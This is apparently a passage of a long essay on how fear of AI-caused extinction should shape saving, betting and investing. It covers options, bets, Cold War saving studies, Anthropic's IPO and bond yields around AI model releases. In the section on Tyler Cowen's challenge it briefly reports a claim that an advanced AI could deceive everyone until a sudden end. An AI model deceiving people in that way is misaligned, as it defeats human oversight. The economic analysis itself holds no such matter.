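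Someone who thinks AI will be enormously profitable and then kill everyone pushes up Nvidia's price by buying its shares, just as an enthusiast does, so the price reflects only the first half of their belief. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) says the investment advice that people worried about AI safety have given him is mostly optimistic, such as buying Nvidia or options that pay if the stock market soars. He argues that, for an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. He finds it "a little embarrassing" for them that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism.

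### Cowen's challenge

The economist Tyler Cowen has been pressing people who fear AI to bet on a fall in the market. In Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he wrote that even if nobody can collect after the apocalypse, they could profit from signs of trouble beforehand by betting against some markets or buying volatility, meaning assets that pay when prices swing widely. At a conference, he said, many of them told him the end would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI could deceive everyone. Cowen replied that this amounts to predicting that years of further evidence will persuade no investors, and asked why the worriers are already persuaded if the evidence is that weak.

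Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026) quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who says his median expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, so betting against shares would be a terrible idea. He also sees a real risk that AI will kill everyone, but then the bet would be pointless. Cowen advises holding ordinary investments and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money puts. An out-of-the-money put is the right to sell an asset until a fixed date at a fixed price below the current one. If the fixed price is far below the current one, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash.

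Suppose a one-year put costs $10,000 and lets its owner sell shares now worth $1 million for $700,000. If the shares halve, it pays $200,000, so it is a good bet for anyone who sees more than a 5% yearly chance that shares will halve with enough time left to spend the money. Now suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction each year, but that a crash would come first in only a fifth of cases. The extinction risk gives them only a 2% chance of a payout each year, so the put is a bad bet for them unless they also expect crashes for other reasons. People who are equally afraid of extinction can therefore disagree about whether to buy the put if they disagree about how likely a visible disaster is beforehand.

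Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) answers the objection that by the time anyone is worried, AI systems will already control all the infrastructure. Cowen points out that the person making this objection is already worried. He thinks it is absurd to see trouble coming and expect nobody else to notice as it gets worse.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody will ever be persuaded, but the put pays only if the market falls a long way. If investors who own 5% of all shares become frightened and sell, others may buy at only slightly lower prices. AI companies' profits might also grow fast enough to raise share prices while the danger increases.

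Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about the world's most pressing problems, raised objections about timing and about which shares to bet against. Cowen answered that if worried people can't tell which shares would fall, the risk must not be very systemic, and that they can buy puts despite being unsure of the date. On timing, the example mostly supports him. Someone who spends $10,000 a year on puts and could otherwise earn 4% on the money comes out ahead if shares halve at any time in the first 14 years. But the crash has to be quick. If shares fell 20% a year for three years, they would lose almost half their value, and a new put bought each year would never pay out.

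Timing is a bigger problem for short sellers. Suppose Fay borrows $100,000 of shares, sells them, and leaves the proceeds with her broker along with $50,000 of her own money as collateral. If the collateral gets too small relative to the position, the broker asks for more money, which is known as a margin call. If her broker requires the account to hold at least 30% more than the shares are worth, she gets a margin call once they rise by about 15%. If she can't pay, the broker closes the position, and she gets nothing from a crash the following year. People like Chivers expect a boom before any disaster, which is when this would happen.

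Cowen also says that if the world ends suddenly, someone who used savings to buy puts dies without having consumed any less. That is true for people who would otherwise have left the savings alone, but Fay would have spent them.

Fear of extinction alone doesn't give her a reason to bet against shares. Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reposts an article by Model Thinking that works out the best mix of bonds, AI shares and other shares for someone who expects doom. A higher chance of doom makes people spend more, but it doesn't change how they divide what they still invest. In the simplest version of this kind of model, the fraction of wealth to put in shares is

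(expected return on shares − interest rate) / (relative risk aversion × variance of returns)

If shares are expected to return five percentage points more than bonds, with a standard deviation of 18%, an investor with relative risk aversion of 3 should hold about 51% of their portfolio in shares. This applies to both Fay and Gus, although Fay has less to invest each year. It assumes that both face the same returns for as long as people survive to collect them. If Fay expects a crash before extinction, she is also a disaster pessimist and should hold fewer shares or buy puts.

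Cowen suspects that worriers don't buy puts because deep down they doubt that things will get that bad. That may be true of some, but many could avoid puts because they expect either a boom or sudden death.

### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on the end of the world if the pessimist is paid before it happens. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute that Soares now runs. In January 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth on that date.

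Doubling money in 13 years requires a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation (2^(1/13) − 1). Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that.

Caplan (2026) says in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that nobody else offered to make the same bet until Greg Colburn did. Colburn received $250 and owes $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. Since less than four years remain, this is a return of at least 19% a year.

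| | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Colburn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist receives | $100 | $250 |
| Pessimist owes in January 2030, after inflation | $200 | $500 |
| Yearly return to Caplan | 5.5% | at least 19% |
| Chance of the end by 2030 needed to make it worthwhile | 15% | at least 41% |

The last row assumes the pessimist has a discount factor of 0.96, no savings, no cheaper way to borrow, and steady spending if the world continues. Fay's 10% annual hazard implies a 34% chance of extinction within four years, so she would accept Yudkowsky's terms and refuse Colburn's.

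Someone with savings would do better to refuse both. If Yudkowsky had $100 earning 2% after inflation, spending it in 2017 would leave him $129 poorer in 2030, while taking the bet would leave him owing $200. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the point was to put two well-known people's predictions on record.

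Yudkowsky said the bet didn't necessarily show a strong belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so Yudkowsky wanted Caplan's luck on the side of the world surviving.

These bets are also hard to make large. Caplan has to trust that Yudkowsky, who expects the world to end, will have $200 ready if it doesn't. If the stakes were $1 million, Caplan would want collateral. But at an interest rate of 2%, setting aside enough in 2017 to pay $200 in 2030 takes $155, more than the $100 Yudkowsky received. A bet that guaranteed repayment would therefore leave the pessimist with less to spend before the expected catastrophe than if he hadn't bet.

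Caplan thinks people who expect AI doom should borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, but he says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Chow and colleagues note that borrowing has an advantage over trading because it pays off even if other investors never realize what is coming. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 at no interest expects to repay $5, so the loan is attractive at any interest rate below 100%. But banks don't lend people large sums to spend now and repay decades later. The closest most people can get may be a cheap 30-year mortgage, which Shulman said attracted investors who expected transformative AI soon.

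### Why a prediction market on extinction can't work

Suppose a website sells one contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct before 2030 and another that pays $1 if it doesn't. The first is worthless as an investment because nobody would be alive to collect. The second pays whenever anyone is alive to collect, so it is worth the same as a safe bond that pays $1 in 2030.

If the interest rate is 4.2% and there are four years to go, the second contract is worth 85 cents even though no trader sees any chance of extinction. An observer might mistake the 15-cent discount for a 15% chance of extinction. If everyone came to share Fay's beliefs, the contract would fall to 56 cents, but only because the interest rate had risen to 15.7%. The same bond would also cost 56 cents, so the contract adds no information beyond what the bond market already provides.

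There would also be almost no trade. To sell the second contract for 85 cents, the website needs somebody else to pay 15 cents for the first, and only a person making a joke or a political statement would do that.

Traders can bet on events that leave survivors, but fear of extinction can distort those prices too. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that governments will stop the most dangerous AI research by 2030, and that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving if they do and a 50% chance if they don't. Money is useful only if the trader is alive, so a contract that pays $1 in 2030 if governments act is worth 0.18/(0.18 + 0.40), or about 31%, as much to the trader as one that pays $1 in 2030 regardless. If such traders set the price, it would imply about a 31% chance of government action, even though they believe the chance is 20%.

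### Trading with other people's money

Professional investors could bet on a catastrophe with far more money than Fay has, but their clients can withdraw it. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, studied fund managers who trade against prices they believe are wrong. The clients can't judge the trades directly, so they look at recent returns and withdraw money after losses. Suppose a fund with $100 million bets against overpriced bonds, and the bonds become even more overpriced. The fund loses $20 million, and its clients withdraw another $20 million. It then has only $60 million to invest, even though the bet has become more attractive.

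In most markets, a mistaken price eventually corrects, and managers who bet against it and held their positions profit. When the mistake is about the risk of extinction, that may never happen. Marcel D, commenting on Jakob's post, described the ordinary process as a feedback loop in which people who know something profit from it and have more money to correct prices with, while others see their success and copy them. A manager who correctly expects extinction can't show clients a record of having been right.

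Short selling can also be expensive or impossible. Edward Miller argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* (1977) that when it is, prices reflect the views of optimists. Suppose ten investors value a block of shares in a company at $10, $20 and so on up to $100. There are only two blocks, each investor can afford one, and nobody can sell short. The two most optimistic investors buy them at a price between $80 and $90, although the average valuation is $55. The price would stay the same even if the five most pessimistic investors decided that the company was worthless.

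Miller's argument fits the shares of private AI companies, which outsiders can rarely bet against. But it doesn't explain calm prices for US government bonds. Chow and colleagues point out that anyone with a brokerage account can buy a fund that bets against those bonds.

The bond market has a different problem because the people who decide how much to save usually aren't the people who trade. A commenter on an appendix by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that fund managers earn rewards for picking better shares, so shares should be priced accurately relative to each other. But no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, and to advise clients to spend their money if it is 10%. The commenter therefore expected interest rates to be less reliable than share prices.

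People who expect catastrophe might not bet on it when they invest on behalf of others. Pension fund managers who have to pay pensions in 2060 buy bonds that mature around then, whatever they personally expect to happen before that. If they became convinced that nobody would live to draw a pension, they could spend their own savings, but they couldn't stop workers from contributing to the fund. Workers with the same information could save less, although many have their contributions taken out of their wages automatically.

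The commenter's argument is weaker for hedge funds, which can bet against bonds whenever they think rates will rise. A manager who expects other investors to panic about AI this year can make that bet and collect a bonus this year if it pays off. A manager who expects extinction in five years but no panic beforehand has nothing to gain from the bet, and might lose their job if bond prices rose in the meantime.

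## What do people who expect catastrophe do with their money?

Fay gets poorer in the model because she adjusts her spending to her fears. Real people might not, since many never connect their beliefs about extinction with their savings. Few people have ever expected extinction soon, so most of the evidence on whether such fears reduce saving comes from people who expected to die young or who feared a nuclear war.

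### Expecting to die young

In *YOLO*, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) surveyed people's beliefs about their own survival and found that the young underestimate their chances and the old overestimate them. An earlier version of the paper gives the example of a 28-year-old man who has a 99.4% chance of living another five years but believes it is 92.8%. His belief implies a risk of dying of about 1.5% a year, when the real risk is about 0.1%. In the model with Fay and Gus, that mistake would raise his spending from 4.1% of his wealth a year to 5.4%.

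The paper puts these beliefs into a standard model of how people save over a lifetime. Young people in the model save 26% less than they would if they knew their true chances of survival, and retirees draw down their savings 27% more slowly. The model also fits data on people's spending much better with the mistaken beliefs than with the true chances. The 26% comes from the model, not from observed saving. In the survey, people who were gloomier about their survival saved less, even after controls for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and socioeconomic background. This is only a correlation, since people who care little about the future may both save less and look after themselves badly, and so expect to die sooner.

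Stronger evidence comes from cases where something outside people's control changed how long they expected to live. Chow and colleagues review several of these. Baranov and Kohler (2018) studied a new AIDS treatment that reached different parts of Malawi at different times, and found that people saved more and spent more on education where it had arrived. Ciancio and co-authors (2020), also working in Malawi, gave accurate information about life expectancy to people who were too pessimistic about it, and those people then put more money into farming and livestock. The second study is the cleaner test because it changed only what people believed, while the AIDS treatment also kept people well enough to work.

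Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) studied Huntington's disease, an inherited illness that cuts life expectancy to about 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A degree takes money and years now and pays off over a career, so skipping one is a way of saving less. A whole population can also invest more in education when people expect to live longer. Deaths in childbirth fell sharply in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, and Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) found that each extra year of life expectancy raised schooling by about 3%.

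It's hard to say whether fear of extinction would have a bigger or smaller effect than these. Someone who will die at 60 can still leave a house to their children, which gives them a reason to save that Fay lacks. But a genetic test for Huntington's is far more convincing than a forecast about AI, and most people who worry about extinction are unsure it will happen. Even a 50% chance five years away reduced Hal's relative wealth by only about 16%.

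### Fear of nuclear war

The Cold War is a closer comparison, because everyone shared the danger. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was at least 50%. Most Americans assumed that such a war would be nuclear, and in some surveys as many as 60% rated their chances of surviving it as poor.

Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared private saving in 20 rich countries between 1981 and 1984 with the share of people in each who thought a world war was at least 50% likely. Americans were the most afraid of war and among the lowest savers. In a 1986 poll, 49% of Americans gave that answer, compared with 15% of Japanese, whose saving rate in the early 1980s was about twice the American rate.

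The comparison also took account of income growth, the age of the population, state pensions and how many older men still worked. With these held constant, a country where ten more people in every hundred feared war had a saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. The result held after dropping the United States from the sample and controlling for military spending. The main estimate gave large countries more weight, but without the weights the effect fell to about 2.2 points and was no longer statistically significant. Slemrod (1990), the published version, reports the same 4.1 points for 19 countries.

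I find it easier to believe the direction of this result than its size.

If ten more people in every hundred come to fear war, nobody else changes their behavior, and the country's saving rate falls by 4.1 points, each newly frightened person must be spending an extra 41% of an average income every year. Few people could keep that up. Either the estimate is too high or the poll answers also reflect a wider gloom that affected people who gave lower odds of war.

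Earlier studies had mixed results. Slemrod found in 1986 that Americans saved less in years when two measures of nuclear fear were high, and Hendershott and Peek got similar results with other definitions of saving. Russett and Lackey (1985) found no consistent pattern in the national figures of several advanced countries, but among individual Americans who saved something, the more frightened saved less.

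These studies relied on data collected for other reasons. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes plans for the first survey written specifically to test whether fear of war reduces saving. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod 1992) reports on telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who thought nuclear war more likely were less likely to be saving and more likely to be drawing down their savings. Their saving had also changed for the worse, and they planned to save less relative to their current saving. The pattern held after controls for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. The sample was only 431 people, and a survey like this can't rule out that some unmeasured trait made people both fearful and short of money.

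Russett et al. (1994), in *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings*, reexamined the national figures using a better series of polls and found that expecting war significantly reduced American saving during much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues reverses the American findings, reporting that fear of nuclear war goes along with higher saving. The original papers found that it goes along with lower saving, which fits the draft's own theory. The mix-up may come from the Doomsday Clock, which some of the studies used as a measure of danger. More minutes to midnight means less danger, so saving rises with the number of minutes.

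In models of disaster pessimists, people who expect to survive a disaster save more for it. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but Americans in the Cold War saved less. They may have expected to die, or doubted that a bank account would be worth anything after a war.

### Researchers who stopped saving

The evidence on people who expect an AI catastrophe comes mostly from interviews. *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (不懂经, 2026) is a Chinese republication of a Business Insider article for which the journalist Rob Price interviewed worried technology workers. Several had stopped saving for retirement and planned to spend what they had within a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that he has less money each year than the year before. His is the clearest case in these reports of someone using up their wealth, since Soares has only stopped adding to a retirement account.

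Stopping contributions can still make a large difference. Suppose a worker has $100,000 in a retirement account that earns 5% a year and would normally add $15,000 a year. After ten years the account holds $352,000 with the contributions and $163,000 without them. If the worker spends the $15,000 each year instead, they end up with less than half the wealth without making a withdrawal. If they save it in another account, only their tax bill changes.

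Price also interviewed an AI safety researcher, identified by the pseudonym Henry, who thinks there is about a 50% chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. Henry gives a third of his income to nonprofits that work on AI safety. He is also building a shelter against engineered germs, with a pressurized tent, air filters and three years of food, for less than $10,000. The donations fit someone who sees little use for money later on. Building the shelter is closer to what a disaster pessimist would do, because it is useful only in a catastrophe that Henry can survive.

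People who expect AI to make everyone rich have the same reason to stop saving as people who expect catastrophe. Elon Musk has said that retirement saving won't matter because AI will bring abundance (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Business Insider then asked its newsletter readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop. Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?* reports that of about 200 people who replied, 6% said they would let AI take care of their future and 94% said they would keep saving. People who answer a newsletter's question about retirement probably care about retirement, so the true share who would stop could be higher, but the poll doesn't suggest that large numbers of people would.

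Even worried people have reasons to keep their money. In a LessWrong discussion of *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI*, one commenter said there was little to buy in 2026 that would improve their life. They wanted free time, and money became especially valuable to them once they could live off their investments and never work again. Someone like this might keep saving even at quite a high risk of extinction, because spending more now would benefit them little. In another forum thread, *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a commenter said some people recommend saving more than usual if transformative AI is near, because they think the stock market hasn't priced it in and shares in AI and chip companies are a good buy.

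Most people who worry about AI are also less worried than Soares or Henry. In a 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cite, the median machine learning researcher who replied gave a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. In the model with dated fears, believing in a 10% chance of extinction five years away cost 2% of relative wealth, which is too little to notice. If depletion matters, it matters for a small group with much stronger beliefs, and interviews can't show how large that group is or how much it owns. It would help a lot to survey people on both when they expect transformative AI and how much they save.

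### The fund that bet on AI

Some people who expect transformative AI soon have become very rich. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a 165-page essay in June 2024 arguing that superintelligence was coming, and started the hedge fund Situational Awareness the next month. Chow and colleagues cite his earlier paper, from 2020, on economic growth and existential risk, in which the risk first rises as technology advances and then falls as richer societies spend more on safety.

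*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund had gained more than 1,000% and held $45 billion in assets by early July 2026. Then semiconductor shares fell. The fund had reportedly borrowed heavily, with leverage of up to 400%. If that means $4 of shares for every $1 of the investors' own money, a 10% fall in the shares costs investors 40%, and a 25% fall costs them everything. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and the fund had to sell its public shares to the trading firm Citadel at a discount, leaving about $10 billion.

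The reports differ on how far the fund fell. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, which draws on the Financial Times, says the fund managed more than $20 billion before the crisis. The $45 billion figure may include shares bought with borrowed money. If each investor's stake shrank in line with the fund, people who invested at the start still have between two and six times what they put in, and people who joined in June 2026 lost between half and four fifths of their money.

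The fund shows why a correct belief isn't enough to get rich. In Blume's gamble, the player who bet everything each day had excellent odds on each bet but almost certainly went broke. Similarly, an investor can be right that AI companies will be worth far more in 2030 but lose their money in 2026 by borrowing too much to hold the companies' shares.

Situational Awareness still manages over $10 billion, mostly in private companies, including an estimated $5 billion stake in Anthropic. It has also gone back to betting on AI shares. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that at the end of September it held more than $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian company that runs data centers for AI. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October and another 11% in November. If the fund kept the whole stake, it was worth about $165 million at the end of November.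 The filing shows the fund's holdings on only one day, so Aschenbrenner may have sold before then.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

A much larger fortune belongs to people at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude and whose leaders have warned that AI could threaten humanity. The company went public on November 19, 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion. The next day, its seven founders each owned shares worth about $20 billion, $142 billion in total, according to *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Each had sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, 1.4% of their holding.

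*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. At least 400 early employees have $100 million or more. The total may include the founders, in which case the average for everyone else is about $17 million. These employees don't necessarily all expect a catastrophe, since people join a fast-growing company for many reasons.

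Even so, a group with many worried members now has as much wealth as nearly a million people with $250,000 each. This is the reverse of what the depletion argument predicts. Most of them got this wealth by taking jobs at an AI company that paid them partly in shares, not by trading on their beliefs. Some joined the industry because they were worried about AI.

Their $232 billion is still only about 0.05% of the world's total wealth, which Jakob puts at $500 trillion. If all of them feared extinction as much as Fay and spent accordingly, the real interest rate would rise by less than 0.02 percentage points.

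They also can't spend most of it yet. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, as Sataua reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). If the founders kept the pledge, they would give up most of their wealth, but the money might not be spent soon. Donors often use donor-advised funds, where money can stay invested for years before it goes to a charity.

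Donors who expect little time should spend faster. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that he expects the sense of "extreme peril" that comes with AI wealth to make this generation of donors act more urgently, but he also said that few technology executives have managed to give away their whole fortunes. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If charities spent all of it immediately, the world's yearly saving would fall by about a tenth of one percent.

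### Which belief made the money?

The people who got rich from AI expected it to become valuable soon, or at least acted as if they did. Their beliefs about extinction affected their returns much less. To separate the effects of the two beliefs, suppose four people each start with $100, and over the next five years AI shares rise to five times their value while everything else rises by 40%.

| | Yearly extinction risk they believe in | Share of savings in AI companies | Spends each year | Wealth after five years |
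|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 0% | 10% | 4% | $144 |
| Ida | 0% | 50% | 4% | $261 |
| Fay | 10% | 10% | 13.6% | $85 |
| Jo | 10% | 50% | 13.6% | $154 |

Jo is as frightened as Fay and spends as fast, but she ends up richer than Gus, who isn't frightened at all. The returns on a good enough bet on AI can exceed even fast spending for years. Ida does best because she expects AI soon and also expects to want her money afterward, and her lead over Jo comes entirely from spending less.

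The boom therefore gave the most to people with Ida's beliefs. Fore reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in January 2026 that AI could concentrate wealth enough to "break society". Someone who gives that warning expects wealth to still matter after AI transforms the economy. Musk says that retirement saving will be irrelevant, but he has kept a fortune of about $900 billion, most of it from owning companies.

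Many of the winners didn't need a view about transformation. Amazon and Google own Anthropic shares worth about $316 billion, more than twice what the seven founders have. The two companies could have bought the shares only because they expected Anthropic to be a good customer for their data centers.

Maresca discusses his model of saving in a forum post, *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*. In the model, households that save more to prepare for transformative AI spend less at first, but the extra capital lets them spend more later than they otherwise would have, whether or not the transformation happens.

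## What have prices said about AI and extinction?

The researchers who stopped saving and the founders who got rich are too few to move interest rates much, so economists have used rates to infer what investors as a whole expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in their January 2023 forum post that real rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon.

At the end of 2022, the US government could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation, compared with an average of 0.7% over that year. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%. At that yield, a lender gets back about 30 pence of purchasing power for every pound after 50 years.

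In 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra gave 2040 as her median date for transformative AI. Chow and colleagues also put her forecasts into a standard growth model, which produced real interest rates well above the actual ones. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years, and were either right or making a very expensive mistake.

### Do rates follow expected growth?

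The argument works only if real rates rise when people expect faster growth. Earlier studies found a weak link, and some found a negative one. Chow and colleagues attribute this to how those studies measured real rates. Most researchers estimated expected inflation by extrapolating past inflation. In September 2023 that method would have given about 3.7% for the United States when professional forecasters expected 2.7%, so it would have understated the real rate by about one percentage point.

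Their own study uses inflation-linked bonds where these exist. For a wider sample of 89 countries, they subtract forecasters' ten-year inflation expectations from the yields on ordinary government bonds. They also adjust both measures for the risk that a government defaults.

When forecasters raised their expectations for a country's growth, its real interest rate tended to rise too. Estimates of the increase average 0.53 percentage points for each extra point of expected growth, and range from 0.2 to 1. At that average, a jump in expected growth from 2% to 30% would add about 15 points to the real rate.

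The evidence supports the direction of this result better than its size. Chow and colleagues dropped cases where expected GDP growth changed by more than half a point between surveys, because such changes looked like errors or crises, so a 28-point jump is far outside their data. Expected growth also explained only 1% to 10% of the variation in rate changes. Other things that move interest rates could easily hide a modest rise in growth expectations, but not a 15-point rise.

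Andrews and Farboodi describe a June 2026 version of the paper that still finds a positive link between growth and medium-term real rates. Its appendix lists models in which the link does not hold, for example because consumers are short-sighted or care mainly about keeping up with others.

### Shares in October 1962

There is much less evidence that fear of extinction raises interest rates. Chow and colleagues searched for studies of interest rates under a threat of extinction and found essentially none. Studies of AIDS treatment, Huntington's disease and nuclear war measure how much people save, and one group saving less doesn't necessarily change the interest rate for everyone.

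The Cuban Missile Crisis is probably the nearest thing to a market test. Chow and colleagues cite two studies of it, both based on share prices. Finer (2021) used intelligence assessments, secret at the time, of which places the missiles in Cuba threatened, and found that shares in American companies with more exposed headquarters fell further. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) combined daily share prices from Canada and Mexico with American data and concluded that investors saw only a very small risk of nuclear weapons being used.

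Finer's result could come only from investors who expected some people to survive. Extinction would make companies inside and outside the missiles' range equally worthless, so fear of extinction alone would have lowered their prices by the same proportion.

The calm that Burdekin and Siklos found is harder to interpret. In an economy like Fay and Gus's, a 10% chance of extinction within a fortnight would cut 10% from the price of every asset that pays out later, because people would want to spend their money while they could. But the real crisis lasted 13 days, too short a time for most people to spend their savings. Someone who sold shares and then died with the cash would have gained nothing. Prices could therefore have stayed fairly steady even if investors were more frightened than prices suggested.

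### Thirty model releases

A more direct test is how real yields move around the release of new AI models. They should rise if a release makes transformative AI look closer, but Andrews and Farboodi found that they fall.

One study took 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, and followed US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after. Yields on ordinary bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Inflation-linked yields fell too.

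The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outsiders sometimes see a model early. For example, OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR access to GPT-4.5 a week early. Access of that length would explain only the last part of the fall before the release.

Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side of a date, random dates produce changes this large about 4% of the time, after allowing for the many bonds tested. With 30 days on each side, they do so 13% of the time. Another test, which keeps the release dates but shifts the yield data backward and forward in time, gives 8% and 15%. The evidence is fairly good for the shorter window and weak for the longer one.

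Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases by how forecasts changed on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, but changed little around the other 13, where it moved later.

The 13 disappointing releases may not have been bad news overall. Forecasters' probability that human-level AI would arrive before 2040 still rose by an average of half a percentage point around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

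### Doom, bliss and the price of a bond

In Andrews and Farboodi's basic model, both "doom" (extinction) and "bliss" (limitless abundance) lower the price of a bond. If the bond pays one dollar in year t, its price is

βᵗ × (chance that neither doom nor bliss has come by year t) × (expected value of a dollar in year t if neither has come, relative to now)

Here β is the discount factor. Doom and bliss affect only the middle term, and in the same way. If β is 0.96 and investors see a 10% chance of doom next year, a one-year bond costs 86.4 cents and yields 15.7%. It costs the same if they see a 10% chance of bliss, or a 5% chance of each. Every other asset's price contains the same term, so no price can show whether investors expect doom or bliss.

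With further assumptions, Andrews and Farboodi estimate the changes in belief that would explain the fall in yields. After an average release, investors either expected consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points, or did some of both.

These estimates have changed a lot between versions of the paper. In July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi studied 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, found that yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 points, and estimated that the yearly chance of doom or bliss changed by 0.132 points. That September, they used the median release instead of the average and estimated a change of 0.208 points.

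The latest estimate implies that the yearly chance of doom or bliss fell by a total of 2.93 percentage points over the 30 releases. Investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93%, or about 26% over a decade. Chow and colleagues looked at the bond market at about the same time and concluded that investors saw almost no chance of either outcome.

Both could be right if investors would have accepted a very low return without any such risk. The ten-year real yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so subtracting a 2.93% hazard leaves about −1.3%. But it had been below −1% that March, and the same subtraction would leave about −4%. It seems more likely that the model exaggerates the change in beliefs. Andrews and Farboodi themselves call its assumptions implausible.

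They also found evidence that changes in the chance of doom or bliss can't be the whole explanation. Such changes can't alter the ratio between the prices of two bonds that mature on the same day, but ordinary government bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-linked ones. This shift was marginally significant for nine-year bonds and stronger for longer ones, and it suggests that investors lowered their long-run inflation forecasts.

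### Why good news about AI might lower rates

Several economists have proposed ways that yields could fall even when investors expect AI to speed up growth. None of these explanations depends on whether people who expect catastrophe trade.

One explanation is that the people who buy safe bonds expect AI to make them poorer. A lender with logarithmic utility and a discount factor of 0.96 who expects to spend 1% more next year would want an interest rate of 5.2%. If there were a 10% chance that AI would raise the lender's spending by 30% instead, the rate would be 7.6%. If there were a 10% chance that AI would cut the lender's spending by 30%, the rate would be 0.7%, even if the economy as a whole were booming.

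In Caleb Maresca's model, growth speeds up while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. AI moves wealth toward people who own risky assets, and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to more than 20%, according to the abstract on Marginal Revolution. In his earlier model, households save to secure a share of AI labor, and one-year interest rates are 10% to 16%, against about 3% without that motive. Expectations of the same technology can therefore push rates up or down, depending on how it distributes wealth.

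Chow and colleagues had considered unequal gains and expected them to matter less. They argued that wealthy people have more influence on prices, so the few who got rich would largely determine the interest rate, and that growth of 30% a year could hardly leave most people out. The first argument depends on whether people who expect to get rich borrow. Founders who expect to have billions can push rates up by borrowing and spending now, but if they can't or don't want to, the rate depends on everyone else.

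An AI boom might even push interest rates down. Andrews and Farboodi cite a model by the economist Ricardo Caballero in which the gains go mostly to households that save more of their wealth as they get richer. Their saving raises demand for safe bonds, so yields fall.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) also covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. This makes sense if investors expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, but is hard to explain if all AI progress changes investors' fear of extinction in the same direction. However, open models tend to come from different companies, such as Meta and DeepSeek, so other differences between the releases might be responsible.

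Yields may also have fallen because investors expect AI to make government debt safer. Hanno Lustig, Howard Kung and James Paron suggest this in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a post in the newsletter The Two Cents. Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so investors would accept a lower return for lending to it. If this were the main cause, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper around AI releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price.

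### Better goods at the same price

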